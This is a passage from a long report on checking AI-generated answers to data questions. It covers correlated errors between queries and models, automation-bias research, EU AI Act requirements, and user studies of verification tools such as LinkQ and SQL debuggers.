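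But both queries might misread the same questions. Suppose they misread the same 5% and always give the same wrong answer to them. To keep each query's total error rate at 10%, each must also fail on about 5.3% of the other questions. If those failures are independent, and a fifth of the double failures among them match, about 5.6% of agreeing answers are wrong:

| How the queries fail | Questions on which they agree | Agreeing answers that are wrong |
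|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a fifth of double failures matching | 81.2% | 0.25% |
| Independently, with three-fifths of double failures matching | 81.6% | 0.74% |
| Both misread the same 5% of questions, with the other failures as in the top row | 90.3% | 5.6% |

Queries that share a misreading agree more often, so a designer might easily mistake their agreement for a sign of quality. The share of agreeing answers that are wrong also depends much more on whether the queries fail independently than on how often their wrong answers match when both fail. Tripling the rate of such matches still leaves fewer than 1% of agreeing answers wrong, while one shared misreading in every 20 questions raises the share more than twentyfold.

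Software engineers have studied this problem for decades, because some safety-critical systems run several programs that different people wrote from the same specification. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases.

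Each program was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. The statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the students who wrote the programs had made the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one program checked for only one of these.

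Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, which used only one fairly small program. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

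Coding agents have since made similar mistakes on the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used 23 models to write the missile program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

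Independent programs were still useful. Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote among every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. This drop slightly overstates the benefit for most programs, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting removed that program's isolated mistakes, but a group still failed whenever two of its three members failed on the same test.

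Current models also seem to fail on many of the same database queries. In *FlinkEval*, GPT-6 Astra alone was right on 57 questions and Claude Opus 5 alone on 59. If each model answered 666 questions, as the total number of judgments suggests, both failed on about 79. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about 28. Opus would then have failed on about 57% of the questions that Astra failed, compared with about 20% of all questions.

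Comparing the two models would still have caught many errors. A joint failure goes unnoticed only if both models give the same wrong answer, and the counts don't show how often that happened. If the wrong answers matched in a fifth of the 79 joint failures, about 3% of the answers the models agreed on would be wrong. If they matched in all 79, about 14% would be wrong, still below Astra's own error rate of 21%.

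Other research suggests that a fifth may be too low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models from a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A database question has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so two models should give the same wrong answer by chance less often. But two models that misread "rate" in the same way could still return identical figures.

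Asking the same model twice is a weaker check. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), GPT-5.5 got one task wrong in all ten runs, apparently because it read "consecutive months" differently from the reference answer. GPT-5.4 usually matched the reference, so comparing the two models' answers would probably have revealed the ambiguity.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tested this more systematically with older models. It compared two predictors of correctness, agreement among a model's repeated answers and a separate model's judgement of the query. On one benchmark, agreement scored a right answer above a wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 71% for the separate model's judgement and 50% for guessing. The separate judgement is a useful improvement, but still a poor basis for trusting an important answer.

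Two queries can also agree because the data happen not to expose a mistake. In *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), one query lacked an instruction to remove duplicates but gave the right result because the database had no duplicates at the time. Likewise, if both wards had 2,400 patient-days, the ward with more infections would also have the higher rate, so a query that counted infections instead of calculating the rate would still name the right ward. Designers should test queries on data where the likely misreadings lead to different answers. Jin and Zhu did this for six of their 100 questions by adding rows to the databases so that wrong queries would no longer pass.

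### Listing the likely errors and the views that reveal them

A designer can use the following procedure before deciding what to show:

1. Write down every step between the question and the screen, and what the tool uses to produce each format.
2. List the mistakes that are likely at each step. Past complaints and corrected answers are good sources, as are people who work with the data.
3. For each mistake, make a version of the display that contains it. For the ward question, this means running the query that counts infections and looking at the resulting text, table and graph.
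4. If the formats disagree, note which difference would reveal the mistake. If they agree, look for something that would differ between the right answer and the wrong one, such as a denominator, a date range or a total from another source.
5. Add that information to the display and try the mistake again. Ask someone who doesn't know about it whether they can find it.

The examples below include several mistakes that Jin and Zhu found in benchmark queries. Human annotators had approved those queries, so a designer shouldn't assume that only an AI would make such mistakes.

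| Likely error | Would a simple text, table and graph disagree? | View that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The query compares counts instead of rates | No | Table with the count, the denominator and the rate |
| The query uses the wrong item with the right name | No | Name and description of each item in the query |
| The query leaves out the last day, because it stops at midnight as that day begins | No | Graph of daily figures that labels the first and last dates |
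| The query counts some records twice after combining two tables | No | List of individual records, with a total from another source |
| The query includes school districts when the user asked for schools | No | Plain-language list of filters, with some example rows |
| The database sorts times as text, so 11 minutes comes before 2 minutes | No | Sorted table with several rows on each side of the chosen answer |
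| "Diagnosis" could refer to either of two columns | No | Statement of which column the tool used, with the result from the other |
| The query fails, but the summary says that nothing was found | Perhaps, if the table shows an error | Message stating whether the query ran and how many rows it returned |
| The summary misstates a number | Yes | Result table next to the summary |
| The graph has the wrong labels | Yes | Result table, or exact values with names on the bars |

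Finding missing data requires a check from outside the tool. If Ward B's staff forgot to enter three infections, every query, table and graph will leave them out. The nurse could find them by comparing the tool's count with the laboratory's list of positive tests.

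## Anticipating when people stop checking

A column of patient-days would let the nurse find the mistake about the wards, but only if she reads it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades measuring how much evidence people look at before they act on a machine's advice. This evidence comes from other settings, as participants mostly used simulated cockpits, control rooms and prescribing systems. The important similarity is that a machine that is usually right gives an answer, and people need only a glance or a click to see the information that would test it.

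### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The nurse shows it if she reads "Ward A" in the summary and looks no further. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes justify, so it appears as a pattern over many answers. If the tool is wrong one time in ten and she hasn't opened a table since March, she is probably complacent.

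Research on complacency began with people who supervise an automated process, such as pilots using an autopilot, while research on automation bias began with aids that recommend a decision. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought the two together and argued that both depend on where people direct their attention. Experts are prone to both. Complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as in individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent it.

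Nobody can call a person complacent without some standard of how much checking is enough. One rough standard is to check an answer when

chance that it is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a check finds half of its errors, and acting on an error costs £200. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × £200 = £2 on average. If it takes three minutes of someone's time at £20 an hour, it costs £1 and is worth doing. If it takes 12 minutes, it costs £4, and skipping it is sensible. But if acting on an error costs £2,000, the 12-minute check saves £20 on average, so it is worth doing and skipping it is complacent.

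### Errors of omission and commission

People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automation did not point it out. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes the experiment in detail.

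Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed certain points on a map or when gauges went into a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

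| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the six unannounced events that people missed | 3% | 41% |
| Share of the six wrong instructions that people followed | Does not apply | 65% |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 84 | 89 |

The aid improved performance overall but made people much worse at the events it missed. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

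The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So people can underestimate a system and still not check it. Still, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more (the correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions).

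In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways of getting people to check. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some were taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of these one- and two-person crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. On average, crews followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither a second crew member nor the word on the screen made a detectable difference. Crews told that they could verify followed 3.84 wrong instructions, and those told that they must followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Crews taught about the errors followed 2.59, but they missed as many events that the aid didn't announce as the other crews did.

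When people use AI to answer questions about data, errors of commission are the obvious danger, as when the nurse sends the infection-control team to Ward A because the tool named it. Errors of omission are easier to overlook. If the graph shows a sudden jump in infections in a third ward but the summary leaves it out, a reader who relies on the summary to learn of anything unusual may never notice the jump. The participants in these experiments didn't read summaries of graphs, but the unannounced gauge readings are a close parallel.

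### What operators looked at before accepting a diagnosis

Skitka's experiments counted errors, which don't show whether people had looked at the gauges. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) directly measured what people checked. Their 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could call up the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. The researchers knew which readings a full check required, so they used the share of these that each participant inspected as a measure of complacency.

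Many operators accepted the aid's diagnoses without checking everything they needed to. To test whether training could change this, the experiment let some operators experience a few failures of the aid before the main session. Those operators were significantly less complacent afterwards, though still somewhat complacent. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the operators who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, but some complacent operators still avoided the error.

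A larger experiment from the same laboratory shows more of how people stop checking. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students for several hours to find faults by themselves, then gave them a diagnostic aid. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was imperfect and told them always to cross-check its diagnoses. The aid gave some students a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session and gave all of them one at the end.

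When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 20.4% of the students who had not seen one before followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had. In the two groups that worked longest, students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings when the aid was right, and the others checked 92.0%. Both figures are high, probably because the students had recently trained to diagnose the faults themselves and had been explicitly told to check. People using an office assistant usually have neither the training nor the instructions. Across the three earlier studies with this simulator, including the one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, between 20% and 75% of participants followed the aid when it unexpectedly gave a wrong diagnosis.

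Every operator in these experiments had all the evidence available. A designer who puts a table under a summary likewise makes evidence available, but can't assume that anyone will inspect it.

Inspecting the evidence may not be enough either. Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of the eleven had opened every reading they needed. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation at that point and asked what the students had seen. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. The fifth apparently noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, later described the same three routes to an error of commission: incomplete checking, looking without seeing, and discounting evidence that contradicts the aid. Eleven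 people are too few to show how common each route is, but a log of which tables users open would miss the last two.

Experiencing a failure also seems to make people watch mainly for that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants encounter missed alarms during training. These participants became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer errors of omission, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than before and made just as many errors of commission. By analogy, a user who once caught a misstated number in a summary may keep checking numbers without looking at the filters.

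### How the difficulty of checking affects automation bias

Researchers long attributed over-reliance mostly to multitasking. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and also found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. On this account, automation bias depends on the total mental effort a decision demands, and a difficult check can take as much attention as a second task. Designers might therefore reduce the bias by reducing that effort. The review's evidence was patchy, since studies reported automation bias in different ways and few tested whether it was significantly greater than in a control condition.

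Some of the errors an AI tool can make are much harder to check for than others. The nurse only has to compare two numbers to find that a summary has 21 infections where the table has 12. To find that the tool counted infections instead of calculating a rate, she has to remember that the wards differ in size, find the patient-days and do two divisions. She may have to understand how the database records tests to find that the query counted some patients twice. Shared errors often take the most effort to check.

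*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that counts against a simple link between difficulty and bias. In it, 120 medical students used a simulated prescribing system that gave warnings about drugs. When the warnings were wrong or missing, errors of omission rose by between 24.5% and 33.3%, depending on the scenario, compared with having no warnings at all. Students also acted on false warnings between 51.7% and 65.8% of the time. But harder scenarios and interruptions made no difference to automation bias. A harder prescription isn't necessarily a harder warning to verify, so Lyell and Coiera's explanation could still be right, but it needs better tests than it has had.

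In other research on simulated prescribing, fewer people opened the relevant drug references when they had incorrect computer advice than when they had no advice. People who spent a smaller share of their time viewing the references made more errors.

People may also stop checking before they reach the deepest level of a layered display. *Check the box!* reports a 2023 experiment in which people used an AI-based system to select job applicants. In the first task, the control group clicked an average of about 28 times at the second level of detail and fewer than twice at the third. People who knew that the system made errors averaged about 33 clicks at the second level and three at the third. Individuals varied so widely that these averages describe few of them well, but if a single fact exposes an error, it would be risky to show it only at the third level.

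### Workload, time pressure, experience and reliability

Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 papers on automation bias. In the health-care studies they could combine, wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. They found that workload, task complexity and time pressure influenced automation bias by straining people's attention, and that trust in the aid and confidence also influenced it. Kücking (2024) lists much the same factors for computer aids in medicine. Neither list shows how much each factor contributes, so designers can use them to spot risky situations but not to predict an error rate.

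Knowing the subject helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they were told came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Experience does not always help, and one study of pilots found that the more experienced were more prone to errors of omission.

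High reliability makes checking less rewarding. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and a check finds half of its errors, a person will catch one mistake in every 100 checks, and the other 99 will seem like a waste of time. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct answer raises trust, trust reduces the effort people put into checking, and nothing bad happens to make them check more carefully.

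The paper's own results support only part of this account. Trust rose at first among students who encountered no failures. But students who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than students who had received five (11.4% against 13.6%), and checking did not decline detectably during the two-hour session. The loop may need weeks to have much effect, or a few correct answers may be enough to start it. A single failure had a larger effect than a long run of successes. Students who encountered one early trusted the aid less, and their trust had only partly recovered after ten correct diagnoses.

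### What happens when people and AI decide together

If people checked AI answers well, a person with an AI tool should do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments measuring the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The differences below are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, such as classifying an image. Tasks where they had to create something, such as writing, showed a small average gain, but it came from few experiments and could have been due to chance.

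The results depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, working with the AI improved on what they did alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This is probably because people who know the task well can tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while people who know it less well reject good answers and accept bad ones.

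This is a concern for anyone who relies on users to catch errors, because people often ask AI tools questions they would struggle to answer themselves. But the experiments measured final performance, not how much people checked. The studies were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved anything like a current AI assistant.

### When users of language models check

Surveys suggest that many people don't routinely check what language models tell them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. It also cites an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. People may misremember their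 habits, however, and the figures don't show how much of the unchecked work needed checking, since some output, such as a birthday message, doesn't need it.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used such tools, 82% had heard of the problem and 68% had experienced it. Yet 49% said it had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant loss. Some of that last group apparently learnt about false answers from the survey.

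About 11% of respondents described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One trusted the tool completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when an answer had to be right. This is sensible if people judge the stakes correctly. But these are self-reports from the winter of 2024–25, and the researchers did not watch anyone check answers. Most respondents who had noticed false answers recognised them by their poor quality, which would not help them spot a wrong query that produces a neat table.

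*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomised study that found significant automation bias in physicians who used a leading language model for diagnosis, even when the model was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one or kept a wrong answer. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. The article also cites Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is strongest when cases are ambiguous or rare, when time is short, and when an interface encourages people to accept the default.

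Studies using language models have reproduced the central finding that people follow wrong advice they could have rejected. The newer medical literature also shows the influence of time pressure. Evidence on how people react to past failures is weaker and less consistent. Half of Ryser's respondents reported no loss of trust, but trust in the simulator fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis. These sources don't test whether experiencing a language model's errors during training makes people check more of the evidence later, or how often users look at a table without taking it in.

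### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. The requirement applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions that people make.

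High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. A tool that summarises a café's takings would not normally count. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

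The wording leaves designers much to decide. A notice about automation bias might make people aware of it, but Skitka's crews followed more than two out of six wrong instructions even after learning about exactly these errors.

### A checklist for designers

The research doesn't show how to weigh these conditions against each other or add them up. Where several apply, it would be prudent to assume that most users will read the summary and go no further. A designer should expect little checking when:

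- users have never caught the tool in a mistake, or have caught only mistakes of a different kind
- the evidence is behind a click, in another program or several levels down
- checking takes a calculation, some knowledge of the database or the ability to read a query
- users have other work competing for their attention, or a deadline in the next few minutes
- users could not have answered the question themselves
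- the question is ambiguous, or the error is one that users rarely meet
- the summary names a course of action that users can take without reading anything else
- users think that the tool, a colleague or a later reviewer is responsible for finding mistakes
- a mistake would cost the user little, even if it would cost a patient or customer a great deal
- the only safeguard is a message telling people to verify the answer.

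## Observing how people check answers shown in several formats

The test of LinkQ provides the closest thing to direct evidence about showing answers in several formats. Its participants had a written summary, a table and a graph of the same query result, while those in the automation experiments had gauges and tank levels to check. Li and colleagues watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ, and some of them talked themselves into believing answers that were plainly wrong.

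### How the LinkQ study worked

All 14 participants worked in AI, machine learning or data science, with a focus on cybersecurity. Eight rated their experience with knowledge graphs as 4 or 5 out of 5, and 11 did so for language models. Three had helped with LinkQ's early design. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants thought aloud and described how confident they were in the answers.

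Participants used LinkQ with two knowledge graphs: Wikidata, which covers general knowledge, and BRON, which links software products to known weaknesses and attacks. Only three of them had used BRON before. For Wikidata, the researchers chose some kinds of question that LinkQ had tended to get right in the team's earlier tests and some that it had tended to get wrong. One question asked where the winner of the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2019 was born, and another asked which member of the Black Eyed Peas appeared in the film *Poseidon*. Participants also gathered material for two open-ended reports, one on recent winners of the Academy Award for Best Picture and one on weaknesses in Linux systems.

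The researchers warned everyone that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, and demonstrated this with a question about Harry Potter that they knew would produce unexpected results. The caution icons beside model-written content repeated the warning.

LinkQ showed much more than the three formats. Most of the other displays explained what the tool was doing or what its query meant:

| Display | What it showed | How participants used it |
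|---|---|---|
| State diagram | The stage that LinkQ had reached, such as searching for an item | The clear favourite, which many said increased their trust |
| Query editor | The query, with the model's comments | People familiar with knowledge graphs studied it, and others mostly ignored it |
| Identifier table | The name and description of each item in the query | Useful context for experts and non-experts |
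| Query graph | The path that the query followed through the data | Helped experts judge the query but confused some others |
| Chat panel | The conversation, including the written summary | Preferred by people with little experience of knowledge graphs |
| Results table | The rows that the query returned | Everyone chose it over the results graph |
| Results graph | The same rows, arranged along the path of the query | Nobody used it as their main view |

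### How the practitioners checked answers

Participants probably preferred the results table because most of the questions asked for names or places, which are easier to find in a table, and the results graph repeated the same rows in a more elaborate layout. Some participants thought the graph would look good in a presentation. One said it would be more useful if it showed related information that the question had not asked for. Such information would also have given people something new to check the answer against. The study provides little evidence about line or bar graphs of numerical data, which LinkQ did not offer.

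Li and colleagues describe three approaches to verifying an answer. The counts add up to more than 14, so at least some people used more than one:

- Seven participants followed links from the results table to the sources. For the Wimbledon question, they opened the entry for Novak Djokovic, confirmed that he had won in 2019 and then looked up his birthplace.
- Five looked up related facts. When LinkQ answered "Fergie" to the question about *Poseidon*, they checked that she belonged to the band, that she was in the cast, and when the band formed and the film came out.
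- Four accepted answers at face value. They did this more often with BRON, because they felt that they didn't know the data well enough to judge.

None of these approaches involved comparing the summary with the table or the graph, although the design goal was for people to verify results that way. Participants who checked went back to the source or asked for more facts, which can also expose errors that appear in all the formats. But the linked entries were in the same knowledge graph that LinkQ had queried, so people would have needed a separate source to catch a mistake in the data.

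Participants' experience with knowledge graphs affected what they checked and how much. Those who knew knowledge graphs well read the query before running it, and spent longer doing so with BRON. Those who knew little about them almost never looked at the query because they could not tell whether it was right. Some of them were sceptical of language models and still tried to check, using the identifier table or the model's explanation instead.

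Participants mostly broke the open-ended tasks into a series of narrow questions. They thought of traits that award-winning films might share, such as genre, and asked about them one at a time. Li and colleagues suggest that people may explore less of the data this way. Someone who works like this could check every answer carefully and still miss a pattern they had not thought to ask about.

### Explaining away wrong answers

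One participant saw an answer stating that *Gladiator* had won Best Picture in 2023. The participant knew that the film was old, which should have exposed the error, but discounted this after remembering that a sequel had come out recently. "Maybe that's when it won", the participant suggested. The original film won in 2001, and the sequel was not released until 2024.

In another case, LinkQ wrongly returned no results for vulnerabilities in Google Chrome. A participant reasoned that Chrome had a lot of support, so "it probably doesn't have any vulnerabilities". Security researchers have recorded many, which is common knowledge in the participant's field. An empty result is especially easy to explain away because there are no rows to inspect. Other participants were unsure whether an empty result meant that the data did not exist or that the model had made a mistake, and little in LinkQ helped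 them tell which.

Li and colleagues think that the state diagram was probably the main cause of this over-trust. Watching LinkQ search for items and build a query seemed to persuade participants that it was doing each step correctly. But the diagram shows which step LinkQ has reached, not whether it did that step correctly, so it looks much the same when LinkQ chooses the wrong *Poseidon*. The query graph had a similar effect on experts. If the graph matched how they thought the query should look, they tended to believe the answer, and one was certain that the answer would be correct before he had run the query.

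Some of the extra trust was deserved. Sceptical participants said they trusted LinkQ's answers because the answers came from a database, and one said they would not have believed the same answer from ChatGPT. In the team's test of 120 questions, GPT-4 without LinkQ averaged about 28% correct over the five question types, compared with 78% for LinkQ. However, LinkQ's higher overall accuracy was a poor reason to believe a particular wrong answer, such as that *Gladiator* won in 2023.

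The study had no comparison group. Nobody used LinkQ with text alone, or with the three formats but without the diagrams, so the explanation for the over-trust is based on what participants said and did. People might have accepted the same wrong answers from a plain chatbot. Li and colleagues also do not report what share of wrong answers participants accepted. Thinking aloud could have changed participants' behaviour too, because people who have to keep talking may come up with an explanation for an odd answer they would otherwise have kept doubting.

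### Checking the procedure and checking the data

LinkQ's users were trying to get answers and could choose whether to check them. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) instead asked 22 people at a large software company to decide whether an AI's analysis was right. They told participants that an intern had given the AI a question and a dataset and was unsure about the result. The analyses, including their mistakes, came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early version of ChatGPT's data-analysis tool.

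Participants could read the AI's explanation and open its code on one side of the screen. The other side showed the original data, the result and a table for each major step in between, with small graphs summarising each column. Participants could sort and filter the tables but could not ask the AI any more questions. They also had a detailed description of what the analysis was meant to find out, so they could judge the analysis against a standard that did not come from the AI.

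Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of checking. In checks of the procedure, people work out what the AI did, mostly by reading its explanation and code. In checks of the data, they ask whether the data make sense. Across 52 checks of individual analyses, participants started with the procedure 41 times. When they noticed a possible issue but had not yet confirmed an error, they went on to check the data in 17 of 31 cases.

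People usually checked the procedure and the data together. As they followed the procedure, they glanced at a table to see whether a column existed or repeated a filter to see whether they got the same rows. If they found a strange value in the data, they went back to the code to find out where it had come from. Putting the table and the explanation on separate pages would make this much harder.

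Several examples show what helped people find errors and what misled them:

| What the analysis was for | What the AI did wrong | What a participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the five top-rated Nivea products | Left out products under the brand name "Nivea Men" | Saw the second brand name in the data |
| Counting the different products that were bought in November and returned | Counted units instead of products | Worked out what to expect with the help of the AI's explanation and code, found that the result matched, and accepted it |
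| Counting flights to the busiest city | Counted bookings instead of flights, and filtered the data in the wrong order | One thought that 2,800 flights was too many and investigated, while another compared the explanation and code with the data and accepted the answer |
| Comparing hotel rankings with the previous year's | Misunderstood a column labelled "2021" | Two noticed the mistake after reading the AI's stated assumption about the column |

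The participant who accepted the count of returned products had carefully checked the original data by hand, but had used the AI's explanation to decide what to count, and so repeated the AI's mistake. The participant who doubted the number of flights relied on everyday knowledge that had not come from the AI. Similarly, another participant became suspicious on seeing *Jurassic World* in a supposed list of Bollywood films.

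Participants did not need to be able to read the AI's programming language. One person who had never used Python planned the analysis in SQL, then compared the steps with the AI's explanation and comments. Others felt less confident because they could not follow the code. Three distrusted some of the tables or summary graphs because they didn't know how the tool had made them, although ordinary software had drawn the graphs directly from the data.

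Even people whose only task was to check seem to have missed some errors completely. Of the 52 analyses they checked, 39 contained an error. In 18 of the checks, Gu and colleagues recorded no moment when the participant noticed an issue. Only 13 analyses were correct, so in at least five of those 18 checks the participant apparently noticed nothing wrong with a faulty analysis. The number could be higher, because some of the issues people noticed may have been false alarms.

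The study's conditions encouraged checking. The practice task contained an error to make participants vigilant, three-quarters of the later analyses were wrong, and nobody had a deadline for real work. The study is therefore good evidence of how experienced analysts check when someone asks them to, but it can't show how often they would check otherwise.

### Finding errors in generated queries

Several research teams have built tools to help people check a database query that an AI has written. In *DIY* (2021), Narechania, Fourney and colleagues described one called "Debug-It-Yourself". It links words in the user's question to parts of the query, explains the query in several ways and runs it on a small, relevant sample of the data. The user can then work out the answer for a few rows by hand and see whether the tool gets the same result. In an exploratory study with 12 users, the researchers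 observed some benefits, but a study of that kind can't show how many more errors the tool would help people find.

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, report a more demanding test, which the team first published in 2023. They gave 26 people wrong queries to correct, with one of three kinds of help or none. One kind was a reconstruction of *DIY*, which explained the query step by step and showed each step's result. The others were a diagram of the query and a chatbot that asked about possible mistakes and revised the query. On average, each person worked on 22 queries in 45 minutes.

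| Help available | Queries corrected | Average time for a corrected query |
|---|---|---|
| None, so people edited the query directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation and results | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of the differences in this table was statistically significant. On easy queries, people were fastest with no help, taking about 32 seconds compared with 56 to 96 seconds with one of the aids. The difficulty of the query mattered far more than the display. People corrected 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones.

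Participants still liked the step-by-step explanation. Thirteen of the 26 ranked it most useful, and none ranked it last. Most said it helped them identify errors, but only half found it useful for repairing them. The explanation let people replace a wrong item from a menu, but they had to edit the query by hand to add a clause. The percentages above measure successful repairs, so they may not reflect some of the benefit in finding mistakes.

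Another weakness of the experiment is that Ning and colleagues counted a query as one corrected without help when someone ignored the help on offer. Experts ignored it more often than novices did, so the group without help probably contained more of the experts' work, which would make the aids look less effective than they were. The queries also came from three older models. Current models' errors may be harder to find, since easily found errors are less common.

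One participant in this experiment said that an empty result had revealed a problem with the query, whereas the LinkQ user had found a reason to believe that Chrome had no vulnerabilities. Ning's participants were naturally suspicious of an empty table because their task was to repair queries, and every query they received was wrong. People using an office tool have no such prompt to be suspicious.

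A later tool, *SQLucid* (2024), also explains queries step by step, but lets people correct the query by editing the explanation. Its developers compared it with *DIY* and a chatbot. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, report that people completed 85% of tasks correctly with *SQLucid*, compared with 56% to 67% with the earlier systems. Users' confidence also rose from 3.8 to 6.4 out of 7. This is a much better result than Ning and colleagues found for *DIY*, perhaps because people could act directly on what they noticed. However, the developers were testing their own tool, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

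Ipeirotis and Zheng also ran an experiment in which 20 people who knew SQL attempted the same 12 questions. Ten used an AI tool that displayed the question, the generated query and a table of results together, while the other ten wrote their own queries in Snowflake. People with the AI tool took about 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and 11 of the 65 wrong answers in the AI group came from one person whose system kept timing out. Leaving that person out raises the group's score to 50%.

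The first version of the paper reported that the AI tool raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. Ipeirotis and Zheng later rebuilt the analysis from the raw data because earlier versions relied partly on values that assistants had recorded by hand. Anyone who cites the study should use the later figures, which provide no evidence that the tool improved accuracy.

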